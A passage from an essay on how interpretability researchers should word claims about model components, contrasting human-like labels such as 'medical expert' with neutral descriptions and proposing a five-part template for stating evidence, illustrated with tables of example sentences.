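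But the human meaning of "computer" faded after machines took over the job. People still consult medical experts and hire architects, so those words will probably keep their human associations for longer.

Names are also easier to remember than numbers. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, and few readers will remember what expert 12 in the ninth layer does. Gupta and colleagues accept that vivid terms like "deception" also help researchers explain risks to policymakers, and that very technical language can hide an urgent problem. Ibrahim and Cheng credit thinking of models as human-like with some advances, such as prompting a model to work step by step. They want researchers to keep this approach and add others.

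The main practical argument for neutral names is that a familiar word can make different measurements look the same. Gupta and colleagues give the example of two tests of "situational awareness", one made up of tasks on a Linux system and the other mostly of questions to the model. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, and both results would be published under the same name. The term "expert specialisation" already has this problem. Researchers couldn't misunderstand a neutral name like McDermott's "G0034" in this way, but it wouldn't give them ideas for experiments either.

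### When neutral wording hides something

Shardlow and Przybyła (2022), in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, found human-like terms in 32 of 81 abstracts that dealt with language models. To help authors notice such terms, they proposed three grades of wording, which they illustrate with examples like these:

| Grade | Training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Not human-like | "We trained the model on the train portion of the dataset." | "The final weights of the softmax layer were transformed into categorical labels." |
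| Ambiguous | "The model learnt the data structure during training." | "The model predicted the class labels." |
| Explicitly human-like | "We taught the model how to understand and predict new information." | "The model correctly identified the labels." |

The training column works well because its first sentence describes what the researchers did and its last makes a claim about understanding that they would have to defend. The prediction column shows a risk of neutral wording. Its last sentence tells readers that the labels were right, which is all most of them want to know, but the neutral version leaves that out. "The model's labels matched the correct ones in 94% of cases" would be just as neutral and much more useful.

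In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) describes the same mistake on a larger scale. "Just autocomplete" fairly describes how a language model begins its training, but people use it as if it settled what the finished system can do. Lin notes that some such slogans began as careful, limited arguments and lost their limits as people repeated them. The label "the medical expert" lost its limits in the same way between the researcher's notes and her chart.

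*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* compares two versions of GPT-3. The 13-billion-parameter version gave the correct next token a probability of roughly 14%, and the 175-billion-parameter version gave it 17.7%, so they are nearly the same if described only as next-token predictors. But on three-digit subtraction, the smaller one was right 9.2% of the time and the larger one 94.2%.

A description of a component can be true but uninformative. "Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small multiplies vectors by matrices" is true of every attention head. "Copy suppression" is more useful because it describes what this head contributes. A mechanical description isn't automatically cautious, either. If removing a component ruins one ability and spares the others, "it just multiplies matrices" understates the evidence, which is as bad as overstating it with "medical expert".

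### How to word a claim

A good sentence about a component should let a reader work out which tests it has passed. It needs five pieces of information:

1. the component, including the model and layer
2. the inputs that the researchers tested
3. the measured effect, with something to compare it with
4. the intervention, if there was one
5. the limits, especially rival explanations that nobody has ruled out

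For expert 12, the result might read: "Expert 12 ran on 80% of the tokens in medical articles, 74% in technical descriptions of plants, and 27% in the same medical articles rewritten in plain English. Replacing its output with its average lowered the model's score from 70% to 63% on a medical exam and from 64% to 56% on a botany exam. We have not tested rare words of other kinds." (A real paper would add the model and the layer.)

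The table applies the scheme to five sentences. The figures for expert 12 are invented, and the others come from real experiments.

| Sentence | Evidence it would need | Better version | Evidence that version needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Expert 12 is the model's medical expert." | Removing it harms medical answers in any wording, and harms other subjects much less. | "Removing expert 12 costs 7 points on a medical exam, 8 in botany and 1 in law." | ablation, with exams in several subjects |
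| "These neurons are the model's linguist." | They are necessary for understanding and writing many kinds of text, and for nothing else. | "When Han and colleagues zeroed neurons chosen for one language task in one model, accuracy fell by 8.5 points on other language tasks and 0.7 on the rest." | ablation, with language tasks and other tasks |
| "Claude has an architect that designs each couplet." | One component represents the plan in most poems and directs the parts that carry it out. | "When Lindsey and colleagues added a word at the line break in 25 poems, Claude 3.5 Haiku ended the next line with it 70% of the time." | an intervention before the line begins |
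| "Layer 16 knows where the Eiffel Tower is." | The fact is only there, and the model uses it from there however the question is worded. | "Tracing pointed to layer 16 for one wording of the prompt, and to layers 12 and 20 for two others." | causal tracing with several wordings |
| "The router decides which expert is best for the question." | The chosen experts give better results than the rejected ones would have. | "For each token, the layer runs the experts with the highest router scores." | the model's code |

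The last pair shows that "decides" can hide a claim that is easy to test. A researcher could run the experts the router rejected instead and measure whether, and by how much, the model's predictions get worse. The result would not be evidence that the router considered the question as a whole, because the router scores one token at a time.

"Knows" is more difficult, because some philosophers would reject the sentence whatever the experiments showed. A writer can avoid that argument by reporting the experimental result instead.

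Freire and colleagues recommend that researchers make themselves the subject of the sentence. Instead of writing that ChatGPT "performs at a human level" on a test, researchers would report that they observed its answers scoring about as well as people's. This is often an improvement, but changing the grammar is not enough, because "We observe that expert 12 knows medicine" makes the same unsupported claim as "Expert 12 knows medicine." Changing the verb sometimes helps more. Cheng and colleagues suggest replacing "the model struggles with" a task with "the model's performance is poor" on it, which reports the same result without implying effort.

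Gupta and colleagues propose that authors whose claims go beyond their evidence should either provide the missing evidence or weaken the claim. They would treat any statement about intentions or mechanisms as unsupported until someone has intervened and tested other explanations. People may object that serious risks call for action before such evidence exists. Gupta and colleagues agree that weak evidence can justify further monitoring or investigation, but they want authors to describe it as weak. An engineer could reasonably use an imperfect deception probe to choose conversations for a person to read, if that person knows about the translators and actors.

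Full sentences like these won't fit on a chart, but the researcher could label her component "Expert 12 (Latin and Greek terms?)". Readers can find the component by its number and test the description in brackets. She can remove the question mark once somebody has tested the component on the Welsh place names.
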